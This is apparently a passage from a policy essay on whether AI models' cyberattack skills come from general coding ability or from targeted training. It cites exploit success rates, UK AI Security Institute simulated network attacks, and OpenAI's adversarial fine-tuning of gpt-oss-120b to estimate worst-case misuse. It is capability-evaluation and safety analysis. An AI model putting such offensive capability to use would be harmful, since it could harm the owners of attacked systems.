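Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of attempts that ended in a working Firefox exploit rose nearly sixfold, though neither model received cybersecurity training. Omitting that training clearly did not stop the skill from improving. Anthropic responded by giving Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5.

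The comparison with Mythos 5 is more favourable to the idea that skills can be separated. Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 in programming and in finding flaws but was far behind in exploiting them. If exploitation depended entirely on the ability that SWE-bench Pro measures, the gap in exploitation should have been small too. Part of the skill may therefore depend on specific training, or on some general ability that SWE-bench Pro barely tests, such as persistence over a long task. Anthropic's figures can't show which explanation is right. The two models may also differ in size, data and much else. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's architecture or training methods.

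An independent test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a smaller gap. The institute had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks and judged it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed an attack on one company network in eight of ten attempts. On a better-defended network, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. The networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and nobody was actively defending them. Attacking such networks probably requires patience and general competence more than the ability to build a difficult new exploit, which could explain why Opus 5 did comparatively well.

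Leaving out cybersecurity tasks is also much weaker than data filtering. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web pages, among other sources. It describes cleaning and classifying its data in general terms but doesn't mention removing text on computer security. The model was probably trained on a great deal of text about vulnerabilities but never on tasks that involved working with them. The training data also included text generated by other models, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether any of those models had cyber training. The result therefore can't show what a thoroughly filtered model could do.

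### A skill that nobody taught separately

Anthropic's strongest claim about the origin of these skills concerns Mythos Preview, a model it largely withheld from general release because of its cyber abilities (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, and call them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

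Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have remembered such a flaw from its training data. Since no report of the flaw existed, filtering the data couldn't have removed one.

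If their account is right, methods that start by sorting training text have little to separate out here, because the model learns the skill mostly from ordinary code and problem-solving. A developer could still remove articles on known attacks and specialised techniques. The model would then have to work those techniques out itself, which might slow it down, but it would keep the underlying ability. Removing that ability would also hurt defenders, since Carlini and colleagues report that the improvements that help the model exploit flaws also help it repair them.

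Earlier experiments treated the return of a capability after unrelated training as a sign that it had been hidden in the model. That inference fails if general training can create the capability. Someone could take an open-weight model that never had the capability, train it to program better, and also make it better at cyberattacks. A reference model would gain as much from the same training. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests this is possible, though a developer training a new model has far more resources than someone fine-tuning a downloaded one.

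However, the statement does not show that general ability alone produced the skill. "Explicitly" refers to what Anthropic set out to teach, and Mythos Preview learned from web text that presumably included a lot of writing about security. Nobody has published a comparison with a version of the model trained without that writing. General ability might be enough by itself, but if a model also needs specialist knowledge, filtering that knowledge out of the training data would still weaken the skill considerably.

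Outsiders also can't check the statement. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post from the week of the announcement, raises the opposite suspicion, that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks and defence. The idea is technically reasonable, because this kind of training depends on automatic checks and a program can check whether an attack worked. But the post offers no inside evidence, and its suspicion conflicts with a direct statement from the people who tested the model. If Anthropic's account of Opus 5's training is accurate, that model also counts against the stronger version of the idea, because it acquired much of the skill without targeted practice.

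Evidence from other developers fits both explanations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This could be because the skill comes with general ability, or because both companies trained for it. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. A steady rise across many models is less likely to come from a single special training programme, though developers' training methods have also changed over that period.

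Mythos Preview's example says little about hazardous biology, though, where specialist facts matter more and a filter has more to remove.

### Testing open weights before release

Classifiers and vetting can't protect an open-weight model, so it is useful to know before release how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it. OpenAI examined this for gpt-oss-120b in 2025. According to the model card, the company filtered hazardous material, especially on biology, from the pretraining data, then fine-tuned a copy of the finished model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

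OpenAI concluded that even after this training, the model did not reach the level the company classes as "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the retrained version. This check is much more demanding than measuring refusals, because it tests the model with the refusals gone, and few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or equipment.

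The result supports the decision to release gpt-oss-120b but doesn't show how much the filter helped. OpenAI compared the retrained model with a danger threshold and with other companies' models, which differ from it in many ways. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have needed to retrain an unfiltered version of gpt-oss-120b in the same way. The threshold result could also become outdated, since anyone with the weights can try again later with better data and training methods.
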